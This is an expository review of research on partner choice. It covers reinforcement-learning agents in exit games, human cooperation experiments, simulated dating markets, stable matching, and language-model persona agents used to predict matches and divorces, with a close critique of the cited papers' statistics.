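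Russell and colleagues also let agents learn a separate policy for the second game, making three stages. Most agents now defected in the first two games and cooperated from the third. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes, although by simple arithmetic the longer hazing should deter exploiters more effectively. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possible policies and frequent switching, which make it hard for agents to tell a good long-term partner from one they can exploit. Part of the drop must also come from the hazing itself, because each new pair now defects for two rounds instead of one. More elaborate policies do not always reduce cooperation. In Ren and Zeng (2024), *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, longer memory increased cooperation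 among agents on a grid who could decline to play with particular neighbours.

### What theory says about leaving

Economists and biologists had worked out much of this logic without learning agents. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain why a population cannot stay in equilibrium if everyone cooperates from the first round with a new partner. A newcomer who defected against each partner and then left would get the highest payoff in every round. They call the opening defections a "trust-building phase," although they admit the name is odd. The partners build trust in this phase by staying together.

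In the game Graser and colleagues study, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner b points. Chance events can separate partners, so a pair that wants to continue survives each round with probability δ. If partners defect in their first round together and cooperate afterwards, a faithful player averages δ(b − 1) points per round. A rare player who also defects in the second round and then leaves averages δb/(1 + δ), because its relationships last only one or two rounds. If b is 3 and δ is 0.8, the faithful player averages 1.6 and the exploiter 1.33. If b is only 2, the faithful player averages 0.8 and the exploiter 0.89, so one opening defection is no longer enough to deter exploitation. Graser and colleagues prove that if the opening period of defection is long enough, there are equilibria in which partners cooperate afterwards.

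They then simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies evolved through selection and mutation, with and without the option to leave. Averaged over a wide range of values for b and δ, cooperation was 42 per cent higher when players could leave. The exact number depends on where they stopped the range, but for every combination of b and δ they tried, cooperation was at least as high when players could leave.

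One reason is the same sorting that Russell and colleagues observed. Graser and colleagues compare a strategy that punishes a defector by leaving with one that stays and defects for the rest of the relationship. When defectors are very rare, staying punishes them better, because it keeps them in the pair, where they can't exploit anyone else. As defectors become more common, leaving works better, because cooperators stay in their pairs and the pool of free players fills with defectors. A defector who needs a new partner then usually finds another defector.

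The option to leave also helps a population recover after cooperation has collapsed. Where everyone defects, a player who defects and leaves does as well as one who defects and stays, so leaving can spread by chance. If it does, players who defect at first, stay, and then cooperate if their partner has stayed too can start to spread. Two such players recognise each other because neither leaves. Staying after a bad first round works as a signal, much as it does among Russell and colleagues' agents.

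Out-for-tat may not be the best rule for a whole population, however. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, analyse groups whose members contribute to a common pot and may leave between rounds. They argue that cooperation does best when only uniform groups stay together. Defectors would then stay with each other and out of the pool where cooperators find new partners. Reverse out-for-tat has this effect on first meetings in Russell and colleagues' game, because an agent that defects and then leaves only cooperators keeps a partner who also defected. Russell and colleagues likewise note that this rule puts any lasting pair on an equal footing.

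### What people do when they can leave

Several experiments with people use networks in which each person can have more than one partner. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their connections often. Participants preferred to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. The Harvard Gazette (2011) reports that nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30.

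In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave people more control over whom they played. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and each person started with five partners. In each round, a player made the same move, cooperate or defect, with all their partners. From each partnership, the player earned 4 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 7 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Players could end a link on their own, but needed the other person's consent to form one. Everyone could see everyone else's moves from up to five previous rounds.

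When players could change partners at least every three rounds, between 80 and 100 per cent of them cooperated for most of the game. Cooperation then collapsed near the end, finishing as low as in networks that never changed. Q-learners whose policies don't depend on the round number cannot time their defection to the end of the game.

People seldom left defectors. In Wang and colleagues' first experiments, only 10 per cent of the changes players made to their links were deletions. When players could update their links after every round, cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of proposals from defectors. The payoffs help explain this. A cooperator lost 1 point a round by keeping a defector but gained 4 by adding a cooperator, so players used their limited changes to add partners. By the time there was hardly anyone left to add, many cooperators responded to a few defectors by defecting themselves.

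Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the loss from being exploited to 5 points and making each player lose 1 point when both defected. People then cut ties with defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. Their willingness to leave depended on how much they lost by staying, so people who follow out-for-tat in one game may not follow it in another with different payoffs.

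Players in that experiment could check a stranger's record. In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) varied how much 2,675 participants knew about one another's reputations. Reputations affected whom participants chose as partners, but the level of cooperation depended on whether participants could change their ties. This fits Russell and colleagues' finding that cooperation can survive without records. However, Melamed and colleagues also identified conditions in which fixed networks produced just as much cooperation.

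The closest human counterpart to the exit game is an experiment with 264 students in Beijing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, gave each student one partner at a time. In three groups, students could leave after every round, and the computer also separated one pair in six at random. A fourth group had the same random separations but could not choose to leave. In the fifth group, everyone changed partners after each round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

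| Condition | All 60 rounds | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated partner, no choice to leave | 72 | 64 | 80 |
| Choice to stay or leave | 56 | 56 | 58 |
| New partner every round | 32 | 39 | 28 |

The students cooperated more when they could leave a partner than when partners were constantly reshuffled, but less than when they had to keep the same partner. In Graser and colleagues' simulations, the option to leave never reduced cooperation, but Graser and colleagues averaged over many generations, including long periods of total defection that the option helped populations escape. The students, by contrast, were already cooperating more than half the time when they started. The comparison among the students is also weak, because each of the two conditions without the option to leave had only one group.

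Students stayed with a partner 92 per cent of the time after the partner cooperated and 53 per cent of the time after the partner defected. Zhang and colleagues class 85 per cent of the students as out-for-tat players because they left significantly more often after a defection than after cooperation, though many still gave defectors another chance. A mathematical model in which everybody strictly followed out-for-tat predicted 82 per cent cooperation, compared with the 56 per cent observed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to students who stayed with defectors, including some who retaliated instead of leaving.

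Russell and colleagues suggest looking for three behaviours in people who know nothing about a new partner: defecting at the first meeting, forgiving that defection and responding to the partner's behaviour in later rounds, and changing their rule for leaving as the relationship goes on. All three remain untested. Zhang and colleagues' published figures combine first meetings with later rounds, so they cannot show whether people treat a stranger differently from an established partner.

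The first prediction looks doubtful in its strongest form. Students who met a new partner every round cooperated 32 per cent of the time, whereas nearly all the trained agents defected against strangers. The prediction about leaving is harder to judge. The trained agents usually stayed after a first mutual defection and were more likely to leave after a later one. When both students in a pair had defected, each chose to leave 43 per cent of the time, but that figure is a single average, so it doesn't show whether students also became more likely to leave after later defections.

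Another experiment could test whether people haze new partners, defecting at first to protect themselves from exploiters. If they do, they should defect for longer when exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points than when it earns 4. Wang and colleagues showed that payoffs affect whether people leave defectors, but their players could see one another's records and so had less need to haze strangers.

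## Simulated dating markets

In the exit games, every new partner is a stranger, and partners differ only in how they behave. People looking for a partner can see some differences beforehand and often compete for the same people. Simulated dating markets model that competition. Their agents usually don't interact after pairing up, so the results concern who ends up with whom rather than how partners treat each other.

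### Similar couples without a taste for similarity

Romantic partners tend to be about equally good-looking. *Self-esteem and the Matching Effect in Mate Selection* (Kaznatcheev, Brown and Shultz, 2010) lists four studies of real couples in which the correlation between partners' attractiveness was between 0.38 and 0.53, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. According to the matching hypothesis, this is because people look for someone about as attractive as themselves. But in experiments that let people choose, they tend to choose the most attractive person available, whatever their own looks.

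In *The matching hypothesis reexamined*, Kalick and Hamilton (1986) used a simulation to show how both findings can be true. Their simulated men and women go on dates and become a couple if both accept. The table gives the approximate correlations, as Kaznatcheev and colleagues report them.

| An agent is more likely to accept a date who is | Correlation between partners |
|---|---|
| more attractive, whatever the agent's own looks | 0.55 |
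| closer to the agent in attractiveness | 0.9 |
| both (a combined rule) | 0.85 |

Agents that all wanted the most attractive partner still ended up with partners fairly similar to themselves in attractiveness, and the correlation between partners' attractiveness was the closest to that of real couples. Kalick and Hamilton concluded that a preference for similar partners could not by itself explain how similar real partners are, because it produced too much similarity.

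An example with invented numbers shows where the similarity comes from. Suppose 100 men and 100 women go on random dates, and half of each group is attractive. Everyone accepts an attractive date 90 per cent of the time and a less attractive one 10 per cent of the time. The first round produces about 25 couples. The partners' looks are unrelated, because 90 per cent of the women in these couples are attractive whether or not the man is. The couples then leave the market, which removes 45 per cent of the attractive people but only 5 per cent of the others, so in later rounds the less attractive people mostly meet each other. If dating continues until everyone has a partner, about 39 of the 50 attractive men end up with attractive women, compared with 25 by chance, and the correlation between partners' attractiveness is about 0.57.

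So a researcher who sees only the final couples cannot tell what their members wanted. Similarly, the Fog of Love agents' frequent agreement could come from concern for the partner or from a habit of picking the first suitable option.

Information about how couples form and how long they last can narrow down the explanations. Kaznatcheev and colleagues cite a 1980 study by White that found a correlation of 0.18 among casual daters, 0.56 among serious daters and 0.63 among engaged or married couples. In their own model, 300 men and 300 women accept dates purely on the other's attractiveness, and similarity matters only afterwards. At each step, partner i leaves partner j with probability

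0.15 + 0.85 · |Aᵢ − αⱼ|

where αⱼ is j's attractiveness, between 0 and 1, and Aᵢ is how attractive i believes itself to be. Acceptance raises this belief, while rejection and being left lower it. If both partners think they are perfectly matched, the couple still splits 28 per cent of the time at each step. If both see a gap of 0.5, it splits 82 per cent of the time.

The correlation settled at about 0.23 for all couples and 0.60 for the 30 per cent that had lasted longest, close to White's figures. But the break-up rule removes mismatched couples, so long-lasting ones were likely to be more similar. Kaznatcheev and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the rule's numbers arbitrarily. The model therefore adds another possible explanation without ruling out Kalick and Hamilton's.

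All these models give each person one attractiveness score that everybody agrees on. This assumption may suit people who start dating soon after they meet. Northwestern University's *When attractive people do or don't choose equally good looking mates* (2015) reports a strong correlation between partners' attractiveness among couples who began dating within a month of meeting, and a much lower one among couples who had known each other for a long time. Preferences may also involve more than one score. *What is a Mate Preference?* uses simulated couples to compare possible forms of preference, and finds evidence that people have an ideal value for each trait and judge a potential partner by the distance from those ideals.

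### Learning one's own standing

Kalick and Hamilton's agents knew their own attractiveness, but people judge their own poorly. In a study that Kaznatcheev and colleagues cite, women's self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with men's ratings of them, and men's self-ratings correlated at only 0.1 with women's ratings of them. Todd and Miller, in *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion* (1999), let agents learn their standing from other agents' responses.

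Each of their 100 men and 100 women has a "mate value" between 0 and 100. Agents can see everyone's value except their own. Each agent also has an aspiration level, the lowest value it will accept in a partner. The simulation has two stages:

1. During a learning period, which Todd and Miller call adolescence, each agent meets a fixed number of potential partners. Both find out whether the other would propose, and they may adjust their aspirations. No couples form yet.
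2. The agents then stop learning, and the program repeatedly pairs the remaining singles at random. If both propose, they leave the market as a couple.

A simple rule is to remember the best person met during the learning period and hold out for someone better. This works well for a shopper, since goods cannot refuse a buyer. But when everyone in this market used the rule after meeting 12 potential partners, only about eight of a possible 100 couples formed, because most agents were holding out for partners who would reject them.

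Todd and Miller's most successful learning rule uses the agent's estimate of its own value as its aspiration level. The estimate starts at 50. The agent moves it halfway toward the other person's value when someone above the estimate proposes or someone below it refuses, and ignores all other responses. For example, a proposal from someone with a value of 80 raises the estimate from 50 to 65, and a refusal from someone with a value of 55 then lowers it to 60. A refusal from someone with a value of 90 changes nothing, because the agent would expect it.

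*A new heuristic in mutual sequential mate search* repeats the simulations and averages the results over learning periods of 1 to 90 meetings:

| Rule | Couples formed, out of 100 | Average value of those with partners | Average gap between partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out for someone better than the best so far | 4 | 96 | 3.2 |
| Aim higher after any offer and lower after any refusal, in fixed steps | 39 | 29 | 5.2 |
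| Respond only to offers from above and refusals from below, in fixed steps | 39 | 76 | 8.9 |
| Respond to the same offers and refusals, but move by half the difference | 35 | 57 | 4.2 |
| Know one's own value and aim 5 points below it | 80 | 50 | 2.7 |

When agents respond to every offer in the same way, those in the upper half receive many offers, become too choosy and often stay single. When agents take account of who made the offer but still move in fixed steps, mainly the upper half finds partners. Moving by half the difference gives a more even result. Todd and Miller found that this rule paired about half the population when learning periods were short or medium. *A new heuristic* reports that the rule is slow, with agents checking about 26 potential partners after the learning period, compared with 15 or 16 under the fixed-step rules.

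The agents that know their own value do best, but only because they also aim below it. If every agent knew its value exactly and refused anyone lower, only exact equals could become couples, because an agent valued at 70 would refuse one valued at 60. Aiming 5 points lower lets a 60 pair with anyone between 55 and 65. *A new heuristic* proposes a learning rule that leads the average agent to underestimate itself. With a long learning period, this rule produces nearly as many couples as the one in the last row, but the partners are less well matched.

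Todd and Miller's agents learn in a limited sense. They adjust their aspirations by a rule that Todd and Miller wrote, whereas the agents that learned when to leave a partner worked out their rules from rewards. Todd and Miller's agents also cannot leave a partner, so they never find out whether they settled too soon.

### Stable matching

Todd and Miller point out that when partners differ greatly in value, many would want to switch. They can do so only if someone they prefer would also prefer them. Two people who would both rather be with each other than with their current partners are called a blocking pair. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs and nobody would rather be single.

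David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists and showed how to find one. Take three men and three women who rank each other as follows:

| Man | Ranking | Woman | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | Dora, Eve, Fay | Dora | Ben, Alan, Carl |
| Ben | Eve, Dora, Fay | Eve | Alan, Ben, Carl |
| Carl | Dora, Eve, Fay | Fay | Alan, Ben, Carl |

If Alan is with Dora, Ben with Fay and Carl with Eve, the matching is unstable. Ben prefers Eve to Fay, and Eve prefers Ben to Carl, so they are a blocking pair. The Gale-Shapley procedure avoids this by making every acceptance provisional:

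1. Carl proposes to Dora, who accepts for now.
2. Alan proposes to Dora. She prefers him, so she drops Carl.
3. Carl proposes to Eve, who accepts for now.
4. Ben proposes to Eve. She prefers him, so she drops Carl.
5. Carl proposes to Fay, who accepts. Everyone now has a partner, and the provisional matches become final.

Carl would prefer Dora or Eve, but both have already turned him down for someone they like better. Likewise, any woman a man prefers to his final partner must already have rejected him for someone she likes better, because men propose in order of preference and a woman changes partners only for a man she prefers.

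The side that proposes does better. Here, Alan and Ben have their first choices, while Dora and Eve have their second. If the women propose instead, Dora gets Ben, Eve gets Alan and Fay still gets Carl. This matching is also stable.

Proposers can never gain by misstating their preferences, but the people who receive proposals sometimes can. Suppose the men propose, and Eve likes Alan best, then Ben, then Carl, but pretends to prefer Carl to Ben. When Ben proposes, she keeps Carl. Ben then proposes to Dora, who drops Alan for him, and Alan proposes to Eve, who accepts.

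### Language models as speed daters

The Gale-Shapley procedure assumes that everyone has a fixed ranking of potential partners and always follows it. In *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that real choices are less predictable and that people may stay with a partner even when they like someone else more. They use language models to imitate such choices.

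The data come from speed-dating events that Columbia Business School ran between 2002 and 2004. Fisman and colleagues used the same data in a 2006 study of gender differences in mate selection. There were 21 groups, each with 10 to 30 men and a similar number of women. Participants spent four minutes with each member of the opposite sex in their group. They then rated that person's attractiveness, sincerity, intelligence, fun, ambition and shared interests, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. They also reported how much each quality mattered to them.

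Kong and colleagues first gave a GPT-based agent a participant's ratings of a date on six qualities and had it predict the overall score. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.03 points and had a correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, which the researchers regard as close agreement. However, guessing 6 every time would give an average error of 1.42 points, according to the counts in their chart, which covers 5,731 ratings. The agent therefore removes only about a quarter of that error, even with the six ratings as input. It also gave a 6 or a 7 in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for the participants, so its scores are less varied than theirs.

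Next, five models decided whether to leave a partner. Each prompt described a person, the current partner's six ratings, a newcomer's six ratings and how much the person valued each quality. The model had to answer yes or no. Kong and colleagues summarised the answers with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in score into a probability of switching:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ + β))

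Here Δ is the newcomer's score minus the current partner's, λ determines how strongly the model responds to this difference, and β shifts the curve. The fitted values of β are all negative. Kong and colleagues interpret a more negative β as a stronger bias towards the current partner, but in this formula it makes switching more likely. The curve in their appendix has the opposite sign on β, which fits their interpretation. The table shows the probability that each model leaves for a newcomer with the same score as the current partner.

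| Model | Offset β | By the formula in the main text | By the formula in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | −2.48 | 92% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.51 | 82% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −1.38 | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.05 | 51% | 49% |

The appendix version is almost certainly the intended one, because Kong and colleagues also say that GPT-4-Turbo needs an advantage of 27.56 points before it is as likely to leave as to stay. That number is hard to reconcile with the appendix's statement that they used scores from 1 to 10, since two such scores can differ by at most 9. Their charts show differences of about 40 points in either direction, which would make sense if they had added up the six ratings instead.

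The models differ a lot even with the appendix formula. GPT-4-Turbo nearly always stays with an equally good partner, while Gemini stays about half the time. Kong and colleagues estimate that Gemini is also the most willing to remain single, valuing it at 3.61 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.09 for GPT-4-Turbo. The outcome of a simulated dating market may therefore depend heavily on which model plays the daters. All five models are now old, and newer ones might behave differently.

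### Measuring instability when choices are uncertain

When people switch partners only with some probability, a matching can be more or less stable, so Kong and colleagues measure its expected number of blocking pairs. They take every man and woman who are not together, multiply the probability that he would leave his partner for her by the probability that she would leave hers for him, and add up the products. A pair with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 contributes 0.06. When every probability is 0 or 1, the total is the ordinary number of blocking pairs. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two people decide independently, which Kong and colleagues list as a limitation.

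They also suggest a hybrid of the Gale-Shapley procedure and the language models. The men still propose in order of preference. When a woman who already has a partner receives a proposal, the program decides at random whether she switches, using the probability from the fitted curve. In the standard procedure, she would always choose the man she ranks higher.

The hybrid had fewer expected blocking pairs than the original procedure in most of the 21 groups, and the advantage was greater with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude. However, the comparison is biased towards the hybrid, because its results vary from run to run and Kong and colleagues looked at the best outcomes from several runs. The original procedure gives the same matching every time, so the hybrid's best runs could beat it even if the hybrid were no better on average. Kong and colleagues report neither average results nor a significance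 test.

Their charts are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-4-Turbo, the scale of the chart comparing the hybrid with Gale-Shapley goes up to 100 expected blocking pairs, but the scale of the one that includes random matching goes up to only 6. Together, the charts would imply that random couples can be far more stable than Gale-Shapley couples. A change of sign between the two calculations might explain part of the mismatch. For Gemini, whose offset is so small that the sign hardly matters, both scales go up to 50.

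A more basic limitation is that the study uses the same models' fitted choices both to produce the hybrid matching and to measure its stability. The speed daters rated people they had just met, and the study has no data on people deciding whether to leave a partner for someone else. The results may show that a matching procedure works better when it accounts for how its simulated users choose, but not that the hybrid would keep real couples together.

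### When language models choose for someone else

Language models may also represent people in matching markets. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether such agents do better by negotiating freely or by submitting rankings to a central procedure. The markets match job seekers with companies, students with high schools, and parents with nurseries. None involves dating, but they have the same structure as a dating market, with two sides of five agents and one partner for each agent.

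The agents were GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hoshino and colleagues gave them preferences from five profiles and let each agent see the others' preferences. In free negotiation, either the program paired agents at random for each round of conversation or the proposing agents chose whom to contact. A negotiation ended when everyone had a match or after 30 rounds. In the centralised markets, each proposing agent submitted one ranking, and one of five procedures produced the matching. Hoshino and colleagues ran every combination of market, setting, profile and model 100 times, for a total of 21,000 matchings.

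The Gale-Shapley procedure produced a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of runs in every combination. Negotiation between random pairs did so in at most 60 per cent. Agents that could choose whom to contact did better than random pairs, reaching 99 or 100 per cent in three combinations, but most of their results were below 70. Free conversation can therefore produce stable matches, but much less reliably than Gale-Shapley.

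Hoshino and colleagues also measured efficiency, defining a matching as efficient if no proposer could do better without another proposer doing worse. Random serial dictatorship, in which proposers pick in random order from whatever is left, performed best. It gave an efficient matching in at least 99 per cent of runs, compared with at most 46 per cent for negotiation between random pairs. But it does not use the other side's preferences, so it does not guarantee stability.

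Central procedures work as intended only if agents submit their true preferences, and people often do not. In an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, only 45 to 55 per cent of people were truthful under the Gale-Shapley procedure, even though lying could not help them. Under a variant that gives up some stability to get proposers better matches, 65 to 70 per cent were truthful, although lying can sometimes help there. Hoshino and colleagues gave their agents that experiment's instructions for both procedures and found that the agents were truthful substantially more often than people under both.

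The researchers had expected the agents to be less truthful than people under the variant because they thought the agents would reason more strategically. The agents' honesty is therefore not clear evidence that they understood the incentives. They may have just copied the preferences they were given, or failed to find a profitable lie. They were also not always truthful. The Gale-Shapley procedure always produces a stable matching when the rankings are honest, so every unstable run must have included at least one false ranking.

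A few false rankings can make many matchings inefficient. In some of the job-market tests, fewer than half the runs were efficient under top trading cycles, a procedure in which proposers in effect trade their priority for places. All the runs would have been efficient with honest rankings. If each of five agents is truthful 87 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five are truthful in only about half the runs.

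In all the centralised markets, only the proposing agents submitted rankings, and the program used the other side's true preferences. The experiment therefore did not include agents in Eve's position, who can gain by lying even under the Gale-Shapley procedure.

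## Simulated couples built from real people's profiles

Some researchers use language models to simulate a relationship between two real people. They turn the two people's profiles into persona agents, put the agents through a date or a family crisis, and use what happens to predict whether the people will match, stay together or separate. The models in Kong and colleagues' dating market, by contrast, answered yes or no to a set of ratings and never talked to a partner.

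### From a profile to a persona agent

Making a persona agent usually takes two steps. One language model condenses what is known about a person into a short description. A second model then receives this description as an instruction and answers as that person would.

*RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from questionnaires on subjects such as conflict, stress and daily life with a partner. A model summarises each questionnaire, keeping to what the answers support, and merges the summaries into a description of 200 to 300 words addressed to "you". It also writes five to seven if-then rules. A rule might be that if your partner criticises you in front of friends, you go quiet and raise it later. Because the questionnaires cover both partners' views, a description can record that you think you listen well and your partner disagrees.

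To run a conversation, a program adds each agent's words to the other's prompt and asks for a reply.

How closely such an agent resembles the real person depends on the task. TechRider's *Primele „societăți AI” prind viață* reports that agents modelled on more than 1,000 real people reproduced their answers to a sociological survey with 85 per cent accuracy. But survey answers are much easier to check than behaviour in an argument. In the same article, James Evans of the University of Chicago says that current models tend to give pleasing responses, which limits how well they can reflect contradictions and negative emotions. A simulated couple might therefore get through a quarrel that would have ended the real relationship.

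### A simulated speed date

Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, use language models both as the partners and as their environment. The model playing the environment supplies topics and events and describes how the situation changes. For speed dates, the procedure is as follows:

1. A model writes a description of 300 to 500 words for each person from their age, gender, interests, self-ratings and preferences in a partner.
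2. Two persona agents take turns speaking. Each turn contains a private thought and a public reply, and the partner sees only the reply.
3. Another model, the "love observer", reads the conversation. It rates the date from each participant's point of view and a third time as an outsider.
4. A linear formula combines the three ratings into one compatibility score.

Shang and colleagues call this score a learned reward. They fit the formula's weights to real decisions about whom to see again. Unlike the Q-learners in the exit games, the agents never receive the reward or change their behaviour to raise it. Only the formula's weights are learned, after the simulated date is over.

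The test uses the Columbia speed-dating data. Shang and colleagues report 8,378 dates among 552 people, but 8,378 is probably the number of individual records, with two for each date. That many dates would require each person to go on about 30, and the 21 groups averaged only about 13 people of each sex.

The table reports F1 and AUC. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found. AUC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen match higher than a randomly chosen non-match, so guessing gives 0.5.

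| Method | F1, information from before the date | AUC, information from before the date | F1, with signals from the date added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of profiles | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Observer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Learned combination of ratings | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Shang and colleagues write that the language-model methods beat the baselines. Before the date, however, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, has a slightly higher AUC than the observer and beats the learned combination on both measures. The combination, which is the paper's central learned reward, also does worse than the observer alone at that stage.

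Even an F1 of 0.67 may mean little. If half the test dates ended in a match, a program that always answered "match" would be right half the time and find every real match. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

Shang and colleagues do not state what share of their test dates were matches, so the AUC is the safer measure. It shows a weak signal, which a much simpler method also finds.

### Critical moments in a marriage

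Simulating every moment of a ten-year marriage is impossible, so Shang and colleagues assume that a few critical moments determine how a relationship turns out, and that people respond to such moments in consistent ways. They test these assumptions on 170 couples, using 54 survey answers about trust, conflict, shared values and communication.

Each simulation has three critical events, such as a job offer, a breach of trust or a relative who needs care. In one example, a letter on the dinner table offers one partner a job 2,000 miles away, starting in six weeks. The environment model describes the scene but may not speak for either partner. After both have responded, it adds pressure, such as a 48-hour deadline to decide. The observer then rates the likelihood of divorce from 0 to 10.

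| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the survey answers | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Observer after the simulation | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Logistic regression separated the divorced couples from the married ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, so the simulation could at best have matched it, and it did somewhat worse. The task is also easier than "prediction" suggests, because the survey covered people who were already divorced or still married, rather than following married couples to see who later divorced. People whose marriage has failed will probably describe it differently from people who are still married.

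The observer's good score may depend little on the simulated crises. Its prompt contains the couple's survey answers and conversation, along with ten reference couples and their outcomes. Shang and colleagues did not test an observer given the same answers without a simulation. If that observer also scored 0.90, the job offer and other crises would not have improved the prediction.

The partners' prompts also contain the reference couples, so an agent can see which survey answers go with divorce and may act accordingly. In one sample thought, an agent cites the code number of a survey item as its reason for feeling that it has no say in its own life. Social simulations generally have this problem. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) reports a review of 576 simulations which found that models could guess the purpose of the research in 65.2 per cent of cases. Some of the group behaviour disappeared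 or reversed when the reviewers reran the simulations.

Shang and colleagues needed the reference couples because the models otherwise rated relationships too pessimistically, especially their own. This seems to be the opposite of the eagerness to please that Evans describes, although a model can be polite in conversation and still give low scores.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shang and colleagues also prove a theorem about matching. It says that the error in a couple's predicted compatibility has an upper limit:

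|R̂ − R*| ≤ L₁ε + L₂δ

R̂ is the simulated score, R* is the true score, and L₁ and L₂ are constants. ε is the largest difference between the probability that a persona agent takes some action and the probability that the real person would. δ limits how unpredictable decisions are at critical moments. As ε and δ approach zero, the simulated scores approach the true ones, and the Gale-Shapley procedure produces the same matching that the true scores would.

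Matching becomes optimal only as the simulated behaviour approaches human behaviour. The short version of the theorem states only this condition and leaves the second to its assumptions, but the proof needs both. Suppose a woman would follow her husband to another city six times out of ten. A perfect copy of her would refuse in four simulations out of ten, so a single run could give the wrong impression of the marriage.

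Neither condition is easy to check. The speed-dating data contain ratings and decisions but no conversations, so Shang and colleagues could not compare what their agents said with what the people said. They suggest, but did not test, that feedback from users would make the agents steadily more accurate.

The proof is also limited by its definition of the true score, which is the score that the observer and the formula would give after seeing the real interaction. Even a perfect simulation would therefore only reproduce the observer's opinion of the real couple, and on the speed dates the observer was often wrong.

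The proof also relies on the claim that only one stable matching exists when nobody has ties in their preferences. This is not true in general, since Alan, Ben, Dora and Eve had no ties and their market had two stable matchings. The claim does hold if each couple has a single score that both partners use to rank each other, because the highest-scoring couple then always pairs up, followed by the highest-scoring couple among the rest. Shang and colleagues' formula gives such a score, but it rules out unrequited love because any two people must value each other equally.

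### RELATE-Sim: couples at turning points

Yue and colleagues simulate couples who are already together. Their theory comes from communication research, where a turning point is an event associated with a change in a relationship, such as a talk about exclusivity, a move or an apology. A central program called the Scene Master runs the story:

1. It picks a type of turning point that suits the couple's current state, draws 30 scenarios of that type from a bank of 1,443 and selects one.
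2. It tells the story up to the point where one partner has to act, and offers that partner three or four possible actions.
3. The agent picks an action and gives a reason, using its description, its memories, its emotional reaction and the story so far.
4. After the scene, the Scene Master updates eight labels, including whether there is a conflict, whether anyone has tried to repair it and whether either partner has attractive alternatives. It also estimates the couple's commitment.
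5. The updated state influences the next scene. An unresolved conflict, for example, leads to a scene about repairing it.

In this simulation, earlier scenes can affect later ones, whereas in Fog of Love they did so only through the running scores. The agents store emotionally important moments and retrieve those that resemble the current scene in meaning and mood. An agent that remembers a broken promise may trust its partner less. However, its policy does not change in response to rewards, and the simulation does not reinforce choices that preserve the relationship. The commitment score influences and summarises the plot, but neither agent tries to raise the score.

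Larrea, Zhang and Zhu presented a precursor to the project, LoveSims, at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. LoveSims used "what-if" scenarios to explore a couple's compatibility. Yue and colleagues cite it as a sign that agents can help people reflect on their relationships and can mirror how people communicate. They add a comparison with what happened to real couples two years later.

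The first comparison covers 71 couples. Yue and colleagues estimated each couple's commitment on a five-point scale, once from the two descriptions alone and once by averaging the results of five simulations.

| Couples | Commitment from descriptions alone | Commitment after simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship status improved | 3.10 | 2.78 |
| Relationship status did not improve | 3.05 | 2.61 |
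| Difference | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The difference tripled, but from almost nothing. Yue and colleagues present the increase as a stronger signal, though they report neither a significance test nor the spread of scores within each group. If that spread also tripled, the groups would be no easier to tell apart than before.

If the first set of scores were whole numbers, the averages fit only groups of 29 couples who improved and 42 who did not. In that case, lowering the scores of five of the 29 couples by one point each would remove the whole difference between the groups after simulation.

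"Improved" means that a dating or engaged couple married. By the paper's definition, a couple who stayed happily married for the two years is grouped with couples who broke up, because their status did not change. A later passage implies that Yue and colleagues left unchanged couples out of the 71, so it is unclear which couples are in the lower row.

The second comparison tested predictions of whether 101 couples would still be together after two years. A model given only the descriptions was right for 49 of them, or 48.5 per cent. A model also given summaries of the simulated scenes, with the commitment estimates and the reasons for them, was right for 65, or 64.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 2.3 to 29.3 percentage points.

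This is the best evidence for simulation in either paper, because it compares predictions from the same descriptions with and without the simulated scenes. But the simulation condition took the most common answer from five runs, while the comparison used a single prompt, and a majority vote can be more accurate than one answer even if the scenes add nothing. Yue and colleagues also test both results against a coin flip without saying how many couples stayed together. If 65 of the 101 did, a program that always answered "together" would do as well as the simulation.

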